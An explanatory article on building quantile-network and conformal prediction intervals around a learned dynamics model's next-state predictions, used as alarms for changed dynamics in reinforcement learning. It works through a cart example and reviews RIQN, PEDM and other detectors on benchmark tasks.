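# Quantile and conformal prediction intervals on next states as alarms for changed dynamics

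## Next-state regions and the alarms built on them

A next-state region is a set of values that should contain the next state of a system with a stated probability. A robot or other automatic agent can use a model to predict such a region at each step, then check whether the observed state falls inside it. If observations keep falling outside, something has probably changed since the model was trained. For example, the floor may have become slippery, a joint may have worn, or a sensor may have failed. An alarm based on this check gives the agent or its operators a chance to react before anything breaks. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) gave the problem its name and its first set of benchmarks. The two main ways to build the regions are to train a recurrent implicit quantile network to learn their edges from data, and to use conformal prediction to set their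 width from a model's errors on held-out data.

### States, actions and the transition kernel

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$ (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), the agent takes an action $a$ (a torque on each motor), and the environment moves to a next state. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a fall, a goal or a time limit.

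Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, write an episode as a pair of draws that repeat until the end. With $K$ for the environment's part, the pair is

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim K(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The transition kernel $K$ is the probability law of the next state given the current state and action, and "dynamics" means only this law. For example, the kernel describes how far a car slides at a given speed and brake pressure, while the policy determines whether the driver brakes late. A dynamics shift is a change in the kernel between training and deployment. Goel and colleagues isolate this kind of shift by studying two environments with the same states, actions and costs that may differ only in their dynamics.

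Engineers rarely know the kernel of a real machine, so they estimate it. The method in Haider, Roscher and colleagues' *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023) is typical. They run a trained policy, record each state, action and next state, and fit a neural network, called a learned dynamics model, to predict the next state from the state and action. They hold out some of these triples to choose an error threshold. In deployment, the agent predicts the outcome of each action before taking it, then compares the prediction with the actual next state. An error above the threshold marks the transition as foreign to the training environment.

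### The region, and a cart

A next-state region replaces the bare threshold with a probability. Its nominal coverage, written $1-\alpha$, is the stated probability that the region contains the next state. The user picks the number, as in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), a paper on planning safe robot motion. When the state is a single number, the region is an interval. An exceedance is an observed next state that falls outside its region. (Benchmark papers also speak of a "nominal environment", by which they mean the unaltered one; that use of the word has nothing to do with coverage.)

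A cart on a straight track serves as a constructed example. Its state is its velocity, and its action is a push that adds a known amount to that velocity. The model predicts the next velocity by adding that amount to the current one, and the prediction is exact except for noise. The noise is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second at low speed and 0.3 at high speed. The policy that collected the data drives slowly 90% of the time.

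In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so at low speed an interval with a nominal coverage of 90% extends 0.16 to either side of the prediction. Suppose the cart rolls at 0.40 and the push adds 0.10. The model predicts 0.50, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.66. A next velocity of 0.58 would fall inside the interval, but 0.25 would fall outside it and the monitor would record an exceedance.

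Even on a healthy cart, one slow step in ten falls outside the 90% interval, and about one in eighty is off by at least the 0.25 seen here. At high speed, an error of 0.25 would fall inside the correct interval, which extends 0.49 to either side. These intervals also depend on knowing the true noise, which no deployed agent does.

### What the alarm is for

The simplest use of an alarm is to stop the system. Goel and colleagues imagine a car trained on dry, sunny roads that meets a blizzard. Under an ordinary policy, the car turns as usual and may crash, but under a policy with the option to stop, it pulls over. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, also say that the purpose of detecting a changed environment is to halt the system.

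Stopping is not always safe, though. A humanoid robot, for example, cannot just freeze in mid-stride. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) treats safety as whether a given stop controller would succeed from the current state. For states where it would fail, the paper suggests adding a recovery policy that first steers the robot back to a state where stopping works. Another option is to hand over to a fallback controller and keep moving. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), a monitor switches a walking humanoid to a balancing policy when it predicts an unrecoverable state or when its uncertainty is high. Under the hardest disturbances tested, the torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction of failure, so an alarm that needs a second to gather evidence would have been too slow.

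The agent can also ask for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must learn when to act alone and when to yield control to a human or AI expert. Each request has a downside, so the agent should not ask at every odd reading.

None of these responses follows from the statistics alone. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, notes that detection by itself cannot prevent harm and that a safe stop does not finish the task. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) monitor a function of the state whose expected value should never rise while the system runs. They treat an alarm as evidence that this condition no longer fits the observed dynamics, not as a forecast of an accident. The same holds for next-state regions, since a cart that rolls off the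 end of its track exactly as predicted produces no exceedance.

### How to score an alarm

An alarm's false-alarm rate is how often it goes off when the dynamics are unchanged, and its detection rate is how often it goes off when they have changed. Neither rate is very informative alone because, as Goel and colleagues point out, a policy that always stops is safe but useless, and one that never stops is the reverse.

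A wider interval raises fewer false alarms but misses more changes in the dynamics. In the cart example, suppose every exceedance raises an alarm and a worn bearing takes 0.25 off the cart's velocity at every slow step. With the 90% interval, the false-alarm rate is 10% and the detection rate is 80% per step. A 99% interval cuts the false-alarm rate to 1%, but because it extends 0.26 to either side, the detection rate drops to 47%. This is why Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, want engineers to specify a false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

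The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, summarizes the trade-off between detections and false alarms in one number. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen step after the change has a larger anomaly score than a randomly chosen step before it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the worn bearing, with the size of the prediction error as the score, the AUC is about 0.93. The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason an operator can't use it to decide when to act, as Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues object in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

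Delay is the number of steps between the change and the alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues call it detection time and record the full episode length when their detector misses a change. An average delay can therefore hide a mix of quick detections and misses.

Published false-alarm rates are harder to compare because authors count different things. Danesh and Fern count time steps. Across their benchmarks, alarms went off at about 10% of the steps before any change, which they consider far too often for practical use. Nasvytis and colleagues count episodes, and set their threshold so that 1% of unaltered episodes should trigger an alarm. Because a 200-step episode has 200 chances for a false alarm, the two rates differ by more than the percentages suggest.

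Detection rates depend just as heavily on which changes are tested. Danesh and Fern deliberately chose mild changes, because a robot that has already fallen over is easy to detect. For their simulated walking robots, for instance, they raised gravity from 9.8 to at most 10.5. Haider and colleagues go further and expect no alarm when a disturbance is so slight that the policy performs as well as before. Recent results can look much better than those of 2021. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) monitors a planner built on a fixed model of image features. All 113 tested shifts raised the alarm, 104 of them in the first block of steps, and no held-out fleet without a shift did. These results count shifts and fleets on two tasks, so they can't be compared with a per-step rate. The number of fleets was also limited, so the true false-alarm rate could still be above zero.

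### Three changes that look alike

So far the worn bearing has played the culprit. It is one of three, and a formula from Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, helps to keep them apart. The probability of meeting a particular state, action and next state is a product:

$$P(s, a, s') = d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,K(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $d(s)$, the state occupancy, is how often the agent finds itself in state $s$.

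A dynamics shift changes $K$, so the same push at the same speed now leads somewhere else. Nasvytis and colleagues call this a semantic anomaly, and Hodge and colleagues give a change in tyre friction as an example. The dynamics shifts in Danesh and Fern's benchmarks are wind from the left or right, altered gravity, and altered limbs or motors. They simulate the wind by changing the action after the policy has chosen it, which still counts as a change of dynamics because the same command now has a different outcome.

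A corrupted sensor distorts the reading but leaves $K$ unchanged. This is a sensory anomaly, for which Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a smudge on a camera lens. Suppose the cart's speedometer suddenly shows half the true velocity. The cart reaches 0.50 as predicted, but the reading is 0.25, and the monitor records the same exceedance as before. One step later the model also starts from a halved reading, so prediction and observation nearly agree again (noise aside, they differ by 0.05). However, the policy reads the same speedometer. If it pushes harder when the cart seems slow, it will now drive the cart much faster than it used to. Danesh and Fern warn of this effect. They corrupt observations before the policy receives them, so a sensor fault can change the agent's behaviour and therefore the course of the episode.

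A policy shift replaces $\pi$ and, because the new actions lead to new states, also changes $d$, but it leaves $K$ unchanged. If the healthy cart is given a policy that mostly drives fast, errors of 0.25 or more occur on about four in ten fast steps. Each is an exceedance for an interval whose width suits slow driving, even though nothing on the cart has broken.

A policy shift, as in this last case, does not require unfamiliar states. A new policy can lead an agent into states it met too rarely in training, which Prashant and colleagues distinguish from a change in the environment's transition function. But the cart had already driven fast on a tenth of its training steps, and it now does so more often.

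Papers have not always distinguished these cases. Haider and colleagues describe Danesh and Fern's benchmarks as adding only noise to observations, although half of the changes in them alter the dynamics. Real events can also combine the cases. The blizzard in Goel and colleagues' example changes the dynamics by taking away the tyres' grip and the sensing by hiding the road, and a sensible driver would respond to both by changing policy. The distinction still matters to whoever receives the alarm, because a worn bearing needs a mechanic, a faulty speedometer needs a new sensor, and a cart that is merely driving faster needs no repair.

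### Calibrated for which data?

Papers in this field often call their regions calibrated, and some apply the word "guarantee" to the alarm itself, as Prashant and colleagues do in their title. Calibration depends on data generated by a particular policy in a particular environment. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* notes that researchers usually collect these data in the same environment in which they later test, and describes this as a serious shortcoming. Mittal and Gupta ask which policy a model's calibration holds for, even when the environment has not changed.

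Suppose the cart's manufacturer advertises a calibrated 90% interval. What does "calibrated" mean here, and which data does it apply to? It might apply to all the steps that the slow-driving policy produced, taken together, to low speed and high speed separately, or to whatever the cart does after a customer installs their own policy.

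## Recurrent implicit quantile networks

The cart's manufacturer can build a 90% interval without knowing the noise. For each situation, it needs the value that the next velocity falls below 5% of the time and the value that it falls below 95% of the time. These are the 5% and 95% quantiles. The quantile of a random quantity at level $\tau$ is the value that the quantity stays at or below with probability $\tau$. For the slow cart with a predicted velocity of 0.50, the 5% and 95% quantiles are 0.34 and 0.66, the ends of the interval in the earlier example. A neural network can learn quantiles from recorded drives if its training penalizes errors in the right way.

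### A loss with its minimum at a quantile

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the data. With squared error as the loss, the best output is the mean. The pinball loss charges different prices for guessing too low and too high. If the network outputs $q$ and the observed value is $y$, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y-q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

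At $\tau = 0.95$, the loss penalizes a guess that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Training therefore raises the output until few observations lie above it.

To find where the push ends, raise $q$ by a tiny amount. Each observation below $q$ then costs more, at a rate of $1-\tau$, and each observation above it costs less, at a rate of $\tau$. Write $F(q)$ for the probability that $y$ is at most $q$. The average loss changes at the rate

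$$(1-\tau)\,F(q) - \tau\,\bigl(1-F(q)\bigr) = F(q) - \tau.$$

As $q$ increases, the loss falls while $F(q)$ is below $\tau$ and rises once $F(q)$ is above it, so the minimum is where $F(q) = \tau$, which is the definition of the $\tau$-quantile. The derivation does not assume that the noise is normal or even symmetric.

For example, suppose the cart starts five times from the same velocity, gets the same push, and reaches 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. For the 75% quantile, the losses at three candidate outputs are as follows.

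| Output $q$ | Loss from values above | Loss from values below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.038 | 0.263 |
| 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.113 | 0.188 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.213 | 0.213 |

The pinball loss is lowest at 0.60, the smallest value with at least 75% of the observations at or below it. If the largest observation were 7.00 instead of 0.70, the mean would rise from 0.53 to 1.79, but the minimum would stay at 0.60. Its location depends on how many observations lie on each side, not on how far away they are.

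A real data set rarely contains the same state several times, so the network has to infer a state's quantiles from what happened in similar states. This works only with enough data and capacity. In theory, the estimate converges to the true quantile as training continues, but the theory doesn't give the error of a particular network after a given amount of training.

### One network for every level

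With the pinball loss alone, the manufacturer would train one output for the 5% quantile and another for the 95% quantile, then train new ones when a customer wanted a 99% interval. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to retrain by making the level $\tau$ an input to the network. They tested their implicit quantile network (IQN) on 57 Atari games, where it predicted how much reward an agent would collect. The training algorithm draws levels at random between 0 and 1 and applies the loss for each, so the trained network accepts any level.

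A single number could easily get lost among the many features that a network extracts from its other inputs. IQN therefore expands the level into a list of features, each built from 64 cosines:

$$\phi_j(\tau) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_{i=0}^{63} \cos(\pi i \tau)\,w_{ij} + b_j\right).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ and $b_j$ are weights that the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. As $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1, the cosine for $i=1$ falls from 1 to −1, and those for larger $i$ oscillate faster. Their weighted sum can follow quantiles that change gradually or abruptly with the level. The network multiplies each of these features by the corresponding feature of its other inputs. Dabney and colleagues chose multiplication to force the two sets of features to interact, though the alternatives performed about as well on six test games.

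The network is called "implicit" because it represents a distribution without a formula or a table of probabilities. Given a level between 0 and 1, it returns the quantile at that level. If its quantiles are right, it can also generate samples, because a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 gives a random draw from the distribution. For example, 5% of such levels lie below 0.05, and these give values below the 5% quantile.

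This design does not force the network's output to rise with the quantile level. In a state with little training data, the network could put its 95% quantile below its 90% quantile, or even below its 5% quantile, which would leave no interval. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) lists later variants in its survey of the field that prevent this by enforcing the correct order.

### The price of a smooth loss

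The pinball loss has a kink where the error is zero. Its slope does not shrink as the output approaches an observation, which can make the final adjustments in training jittery. Dabney and colleagues use a rounded version, the quantile Huber loss. With $\delta = y-q$ for the error and a threshold $\kappa$, it is

$$\rho_\tau^\kappa(\delta) = \begin{cases} w\,\dfrac{\delta^2}{2\kappa} & \text{if } |\delta| \le \kappa,\\[6pt] w\left(|\delta| - \dfrac{\kappa}{2}\right) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

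where the weight $w$ is $\tau$ for a guess that is too low and $1-\tau$ for one that is too high. Large errors still cost in proportion to their size, as in the pinball loss, but small errors follow a parabola.

Rounding the loss near zero error moves its minimum. On the parabola, the gradient from an observation grows with its distance from the output, so the minimum no longer depends only on how many observations lie on each side. If every error is smaller than $\kappa$, the minimum is an expectile, a kind of average that weights errors above and below it differently.

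For the slow cart, suppose $\kappa$ is 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so nearly every error falls on the parabola. The 95% expectile of a normal distribution is only 1.14 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.645 for the 95% quantile. A perfectly trained network's 90% interval would therefore run from 0.39 to 0.61 but contain only 75% of next velocities. A healthy cart would produce an exceedance on one step in four instead of one in ten.

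With $\kappa = 0.01$, the coverage would be about 89%. Leaving $\kappa$ at 1 but recording velocity in centimetres per second would give the same coverage, because only the size of $\kappa$ relative to the noise matters. This bias does little harm in an Atari game, where the agent averages over many quantile levels and is judged by its score, but it matters for an alarm that relies on a stated probability.

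### Memory, and a network for each feature

Danesh and Fern adapted IQN to predict observations and called the result a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN). Predicting observations is easier than predicting future reward because the true observation is known one step later. An IQN that predicts future reward has to train partly on its own estimates, whereas an RIQN can train on recorded runs like any other forecasting model.

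"Recurrent" means the network has a memory. A layer called a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, carries a list of 64 numbers from one step to the next and learns which to keep and which to overwrite. Memory helps when one observation does not reveal the whole state. For example, if a cart has a motor that weakens as it heats up but no thermometer, the recent history of its velocity predicts the next step better than its current velocity alone.

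Danesh and Fern train a separate network for each observed feature, so CartPole, a simulated pole balancing on a cart, needs four networks, and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, needs 28. Each network can give an interval for its feature, but 28 intervals at 90% do not together form a 90% region for the whole state. If misses were independent across features, all 28 intervals would contain the true values on only about 5% of steps. Conformal prediction can be used to build a joint region.

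The networks receive past observations but not the agent's action. Their predictions therefore mix the transition kernel with the policy. When the observations reveal the state, the network learns

$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,K(s' \mid s, a),$$

or the corresponding integral if the actions are continuous. Suppose the cart's old policy always adds 0.10 at a velocity of 0.40, so the network has learned an interval from 0.34 to 0.66. A new policy adds 0.30 in the same state. The next velocity is now around 0.70, and nearly two steps in three produce an exceedance. The state is familiar and the kernel has not changed. A model that received the action would have predicted 0.70 and stayed quiet.

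An RIQN can also predict several steps ahead by autoregressive sampling. It samples the next observation, treats that sample as real, samples the one after it, and continues up to the chosen horizon $\Delta$. Repeating the procedure gives many possible futures. Errors compound because each prediction starts from the previous one. To train the network to handle these errors, Danesh and Fern use scheduled sampling, in which some training inputs are real observations and others are the network's own predictions.

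They also tried mean sampling, which averages several samples at each step before going on to the next and so reduces the random variation between futures. With or without averaging, a long horizon can delay detection, because a detector that compares the current observation with a forecast made $\Delta$ steps ago can take at least $\Delta$ steps to detect a change.

### Reading off an interval

The direct way to get a 90% interval from a trained network is to input the quantile levels 0.05 and 0.95 and use the two outputs as the endpoints. Another way is to input random levels, collect $M$ draws, and use the range from the smallest draw to the largest.

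Danesh and Fern compared 4, 8, 32 and 128 samples per network. Four did worse and more than eight brought no consistent benefit, so they settled on eight and suggested that eight samples represent the distribution almost accurately. But their 2021 comparison measured how well an average distance separates normal from anomalous steps, and estimating an average takes far fewer samples than estimating the ends of an interval. In the original IQN paper, Dabney and colleagues also found eight sufficient for most of the long-term gain in game scores, but they were counting random levels per training update.

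Suppose the network is perfect, so that its $M$ draws and the true next value are independent draws from one distribution. Each of these $M+1$ values is then equally likely to be the largest, with probability $1/(M+1)$, and equally likely to be the smallest. The true value falls outside the range of the draws only when it is one of the two extremes, so

$$P(\text{inside}) = 1 - \frac{2}{M+1} = \frac{M-1}{M+1}.$$

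The range between the smallest and largest of eight draws has an expected coverage of 78%, so even a perfect network would record an exceedance on 22% of healthy steps. An ensemble of five networks gives 40 draws and 95% coverage, provided that all five are correct. A 90% interval requires 19 draws, and a 99% interval requires 199.

These percentages are averages over many sets of draws, and coverage varies a lot between small sets. About one in five sets of eight draws spans less than two-thirds of the distribution.

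Entering the levels directly avoids the problem of too few draws but does not remove errors from training. The outermost quantiles are the hardest to learn, since only one observation in 200 lies above the 99.5% quantile. Neither method guarantees that a 90% interval will contain 90% of new observations. To verify this coverage, the manufacturer has to test the network on data it did not train on, and conformal methods use the result to correct the interval's width.

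### Scoring by distance

The detector that Danesh and Fern built does not use intervals at all. At each step, it takes $M$ samples from each of $e$ models and computes the average distance between the samples and the actual observation:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{Me}\sum_{i=1}^{Me} \bigl\lVert o_t - \hat{o}_t^{(i)} \bigr\rVert_1.$$

The L1 distance $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ sums the absolute differences over all features. A large score $A_t$ counts as a sign of an anomaly. The paper does not measure how often observations fall inside a region with a stated probability, so its results are not evidence about coverage.

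The distance score also loses much of the benefit of a quantile network because it doesn't adjust for noise that varies with speed. If the network has learned the cart's noise perfectly, its samples spread out more at high speed, where errors are larger, and this increases their average distance from the observation. On a healthy cart, the expected score is 0.11 at low speed and 0.34 at high speed. With the worn bearing, which takes 0.25 off the velocity, the expected score at low speed is 0.25. The detector would therefore rank a healthy cart at high speed as more anomalous than a cart with a worn bearing at low speed. Correct 90% intervals would reverse that order, because observations would fall outside them on 10% of the healthy cart's high-speed steps and 80% of the low-speed steps with the worn bearing.

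To turn scores into alarms, Danesh and Fern use CUSUM, a cumulative-sum test that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their normal level. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, write a one-sided version as

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k),$$

where $e_t$ is the score, $\nu$ its mean under normal conditions, and $k$ a small allowance, sometimes called the drift. The alarm goes off when $g_t$ passes a threshold. The allowance makes the total shrink while the scores are normal, and the maximum stops it from going below zero, so a long quiet stretch does not delay a later alarm.

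For the slow cart, with $\nu = 0.11$, $k = 0.05$ and a threshold of 0.30, normal scores lower the total by 0.05 per step on average. One odd score of 0.30 raises it by 0.14, but normal scores cancel this within a few steps. The worn bearing adds an average of 0.09 per step and raises an alarm after about four steps. CUSUM is good at finding such sustained changes, but it also accumulates errors in the underlying score. If the healthy cart starts to drive fast, the total grows by 0.18 per step and the alarm goes off after about two steps.

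The threshold and the allowance determine how many false alarms occur. Danesh and Fern report one pair of values, a threshold of 0.01 and an allowance of 0.0018. Nasvytis and colleagues later derived the threshold from data. They compute the normal mean score from half of the held-out unaltered episodes. They then run CUSUM through each episode in the other half and set the threshold so that only 1% of the episodes' highest totals exceed it.

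### The experiment of 2021

The benchmark has seven simulated environments: three classic control problems (CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander) and four walking or running robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D). Danesh and Fern trained a good policy for each and recorded 10,000 unaltered runs as training data for the detectors. They then made 1,000 test runs for each of eight types of anomaly, with the change starting at a random moment and lasting until the end of the run.

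Four types are the dynamics shifts described earlier. The other four corrupt the sensors by adding random noise, setting readings to zero, multiplying them by a constant, or letting them drift slowly. At most 20% of an environment's features are affected. The changes were mild but still reduced performance. Ant's average reward fell from about 3,300 to about 2,000 under the dynamics shifts.

RIQN was compared with three alternatives: the variant with mean sampling, a recurrent network that predicts a single value, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. All used ensembles of five models. The following results are RIQN's AUC, multiplied by 100, on the four dynamics shifts at a horizon of one step.

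| Environment | AUC | False alarms (% of steps) | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 83.4 | 9 | 4.2 |
| CartPole | 83.9 | 16 | 3.6 |
| LunarLander | 81.9 | 8 | 6.7 |
| Ant | 78.3 | 7 | 2.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 82.9 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Hopper | 83.6 | 12 | 5.2 |
| Walker2D | 86.7 | 11 | 4.4 |

Sensor faults were much easier to detect. RIQN's AUC on them was about 98 or higher in every environment except Walker2D. Its false-alarm rate in these tests was similar, at 7% to 17% of steps.

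RIQN needed 3.6 steps to detect a change on CartPole, where its false-alarm rate was 16%. A detector that raised alarms at random on 16% of steps would take about six steps on average. The comparison is rough because CUSUM alarms tend to cluster, but it suggests that RIQN's delays are short partly because it raises alarms often, even when nothing has changed.

The Walker2D figures are probably misprinted. For sensor faults, the paper gives 74.0 for RIQN, 96.8 for mean sampling, 100.0 for the single-value network and 99.6 for the random forest. In the other six environments, RIQN is at or near the top and the random forest is always last. The Walker2D numbers would fit this pattern if their order were reversed.

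The dynamics figures in the same row may be reversed too. In the other six environments, the overall AUCs, reported in a separate table, are three to five points below the average of the sensor and dynamics figures. This holds for Walker2D only if both halves of the row are reversed. RIQN's 86.7 would then become 78.9, and its results on dynamics shifts would range from 78 to 84 instead of 78 to 87. But the reversal would also make the random forest the best detector of dynamics shifts on Walker2D, which it is in no other environment. The paper alone doesn't provide enough information to determine whether the dynamics figures are reversed.

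Averaged over all anomalies, RIQN outperformed the other methods at every horizon. Danesh and Fern attribute its advantage over the single-value network to its ability to represent noise. For dynamics shifts at a horizon of one step, however, mean sampling had a higher AUC than RIQN in four of the seven environments. Longer horizons mainly helped with slow sensor drift, while a horizon of one step worked slightly better for dynamics shifts.

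Replacing the detector's GRU with a window of past observations lowered the AUC from 89.0 to 78.3 on Acrobot and from 86.5 to 79.8 on Ant, the only two environments reported for this test. The drop might partly reflect how well each version was tuned, though Danesh and Fern tried other settings for the version without memory and could not improve it. Using an ensemble of five models instead of one raised the AUC in all seven environments, with gains ranging from 2.8 points on CartPole to 7.5 on Acrobot.

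### Later comparisons

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), a detector that Haider and colleagues published in 2023, soon replaced RIQN as the standard of comparison. Like RIQN, it predicts a distribution for the next state and scores the prediction error. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM tied with RIQN on the tasks from 2021, but RIQN did significantly worse on new tasks with altered dynamics.

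Two differences in design may explain this. PEDM receives the action, so it can separate an unusual command from an unusual response. It also scores an observation by its distance to the nearest sample instead of the average distance to all samples. When the noise is large and the samples spread out, at least one is still likely to be close to a normal observation. The comparison did not test either difference separately.

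Nasvytis and colleagues set out to show that prediction errors of any kind miss some changes in an environment. They trained policies in environments that already contained random noise, then changed how the noise at one step depended on the noise at earlier steps, while keeping its size the same. PEDM's AUC averaged 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the state itself, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

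On the cart, for example, if a gust to the right now tends to follow another gust to the right, but gusts are no stronger than before, one next velocity in ten still falls outside the 90% interval. The misses now come in clusters, but a detector that looks at the size of each error separately can't detect this clustering. Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, computes hundreds of statistics over windows of ten steps and did better in nearly all these tests. But on severe changes of the older kind, such as a strong constant force on CartPole, PEDM was far ahead, with an AUC of 1.00 against DEXTER's 0.56.

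*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reduced the window statistics to the mean and a measure of how closely the latest value resembles the rest of the window. Its detector trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM. The paper reports that DEEDEE outperformed PEDM in all 24 tests with correlated noise, but its table contains one exception, strong observation noise on the robot arm Reacher, where PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82. On Reacher's severe, uncorrelated changes, PEDM scored higher in four of five comparisons, mostly by wide margins. Simple statistics are thus a useful complement to a prediction model, but they have not replaced it.

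A more basic problem is that most of these papers calculate the AUC by comparing scores after the change with scores before it in the same episode. A model's errors may grow as an episode goes on, for example when a lander approaches the ground, and this raises the AUC even if the dynamics haven't changed. Mittag and colleagues avoid this by running an unaltered copy of each altered episode from the same random seed and comparing scores at the same time step.

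Under this stricter test, PEDM had the highest average AUC, 0.87, among eight detectors on nine types of anomaly in LunarLander. Its AUC was 0.93 when every movement of the lander was scaled up by a constant factor. When the scaling applied only after one engine command, its AUC fell to 0.64, but no other detector did better. A CUSUM detector on its own averaged 0.50, the same as guessing. These figures come from one trained policy and 20 altered episodes per anomaly, so small differences mean little.

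*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extended the same team's comparison to fifteen detectors and six environments, with ten policies in each environment. When scores were compared within a single episode, eight detectors appeared to find anomalies even in completely clean episodes. This casts doubt on the 2021 AUCs, because Danesh and Fern also calculated them within episodes. They started the changes at random times, but this does not remove the problem, since the altered steps still always come after the unaltered ones. How much of RIQN's AUC is due to drifting scores is unknown, because neither of the two comparisons with clean twins included RIQN.

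PEDM averaged 0.917 in the larger comparison, behind Mittag and colleagues' new detector at 0.958. The new detector compares a forward prediction with a backward one, which predicts the previous state from the next. A version with only the forward prediction did about as well on AUC and raised alarms sooner, so the team recommends the simpler version. Most of the gain came from averaging scores over the last 20 steps, which added 0.040 to the AUC at medium severity. Measuring each score against clean runs at the same time step added 0.009.

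Giving the model the action added just 0.010, so RIQN seems to have lost little without it. However, this result is little evidence of how much the action helps in detecting dynamics shifts, because the main comparison included only the four anomalies that the team could scale properly in every environment. Three of them corrupt the observations, and only the fourth, a stuck actuator, changes the effect of a command.

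## Conformal calibration of a dynamics model

Conformal prediction sets the width of a region from a model's errors on held-out transitions. It can correct a quantile network's intervals, but it works with any model, even one that predicts a single next state with no estimate of the noise. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) recounts that the original method dates from 1999 and needed a lot of computation. A version that needs less computation, now called split conformal prediction, followed in 2002 and has become the most widely used.

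### Setting the radius

Split conformal prediction turns a dynamics model $\hat f$ into a region with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$ in five steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data, then freeze it.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly an observed transition fits the model's prediction. For a single feature, the usual choice is the size of the prediction error, $|s' - \hat f(s,a)|$.
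3. Compute the scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$ of $n$ transitions that played no part in training. These transitions are the calibration set.
4. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, rounded up.
5. For each new state and action, predict the set of all next states whose score is at most $\hat q$.

With the prediction error as the score, this set is the interval $\hat f(s,a) \pm \hat q$, so $\hat q$ is its radius.

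The split matters because a network usually fits its training data better than new data, so errors on the training data would make the radius too small. For the same reason, the manufacturer can't use the same calibration set both to pick the best of several networks and to set the radius.

The proof of coverage needs only the ranks of the scores. Let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of a new transition, and suppose that no two scores are equal. The next state lies inside its region when $S_{n+1} \le \hat q$. Since $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration score, this happens exactly when the new score is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores. Now suppose the $n+1$ transitions are exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, and

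$$P(\text{inside}) = P(\text{rank of } S_{n+1} \le k) \overset{\text{exchangeability}}{=} \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The marked equality is the only step that uses exchangeability. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but consecutive steps of an episode generally are not. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Without ties, the coverage is exactly $k/(n+1)$, as *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) states. Rounding up therefore adds less than $1/(n+1)$.

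For example, suppose the manufacturer takes one random transition from each of 99 separate drives. For a 90% interval, $k$ is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the radius is the 90th smallest error. For a 99% interval, the radius is the largest of the 99 errors. With 98 transitions, $k$ for a 99% interval would still be 99, but there would be only 98 errors. When $k$ exceeds the number of errors, the radius has to be infinite, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) note in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

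The ranks also yield a p-value for each new transition:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1}.$$

An observation is an exceedance exactly when $p \le \alpha$. If five of the 99 calibration errors are at least as large as the new error, $p$ is 0.06, and the observation lies outside the 90% interval but inside the 95% interval. The p-value therefore indicates how unusual an error was, not only whether it was an exceedance.

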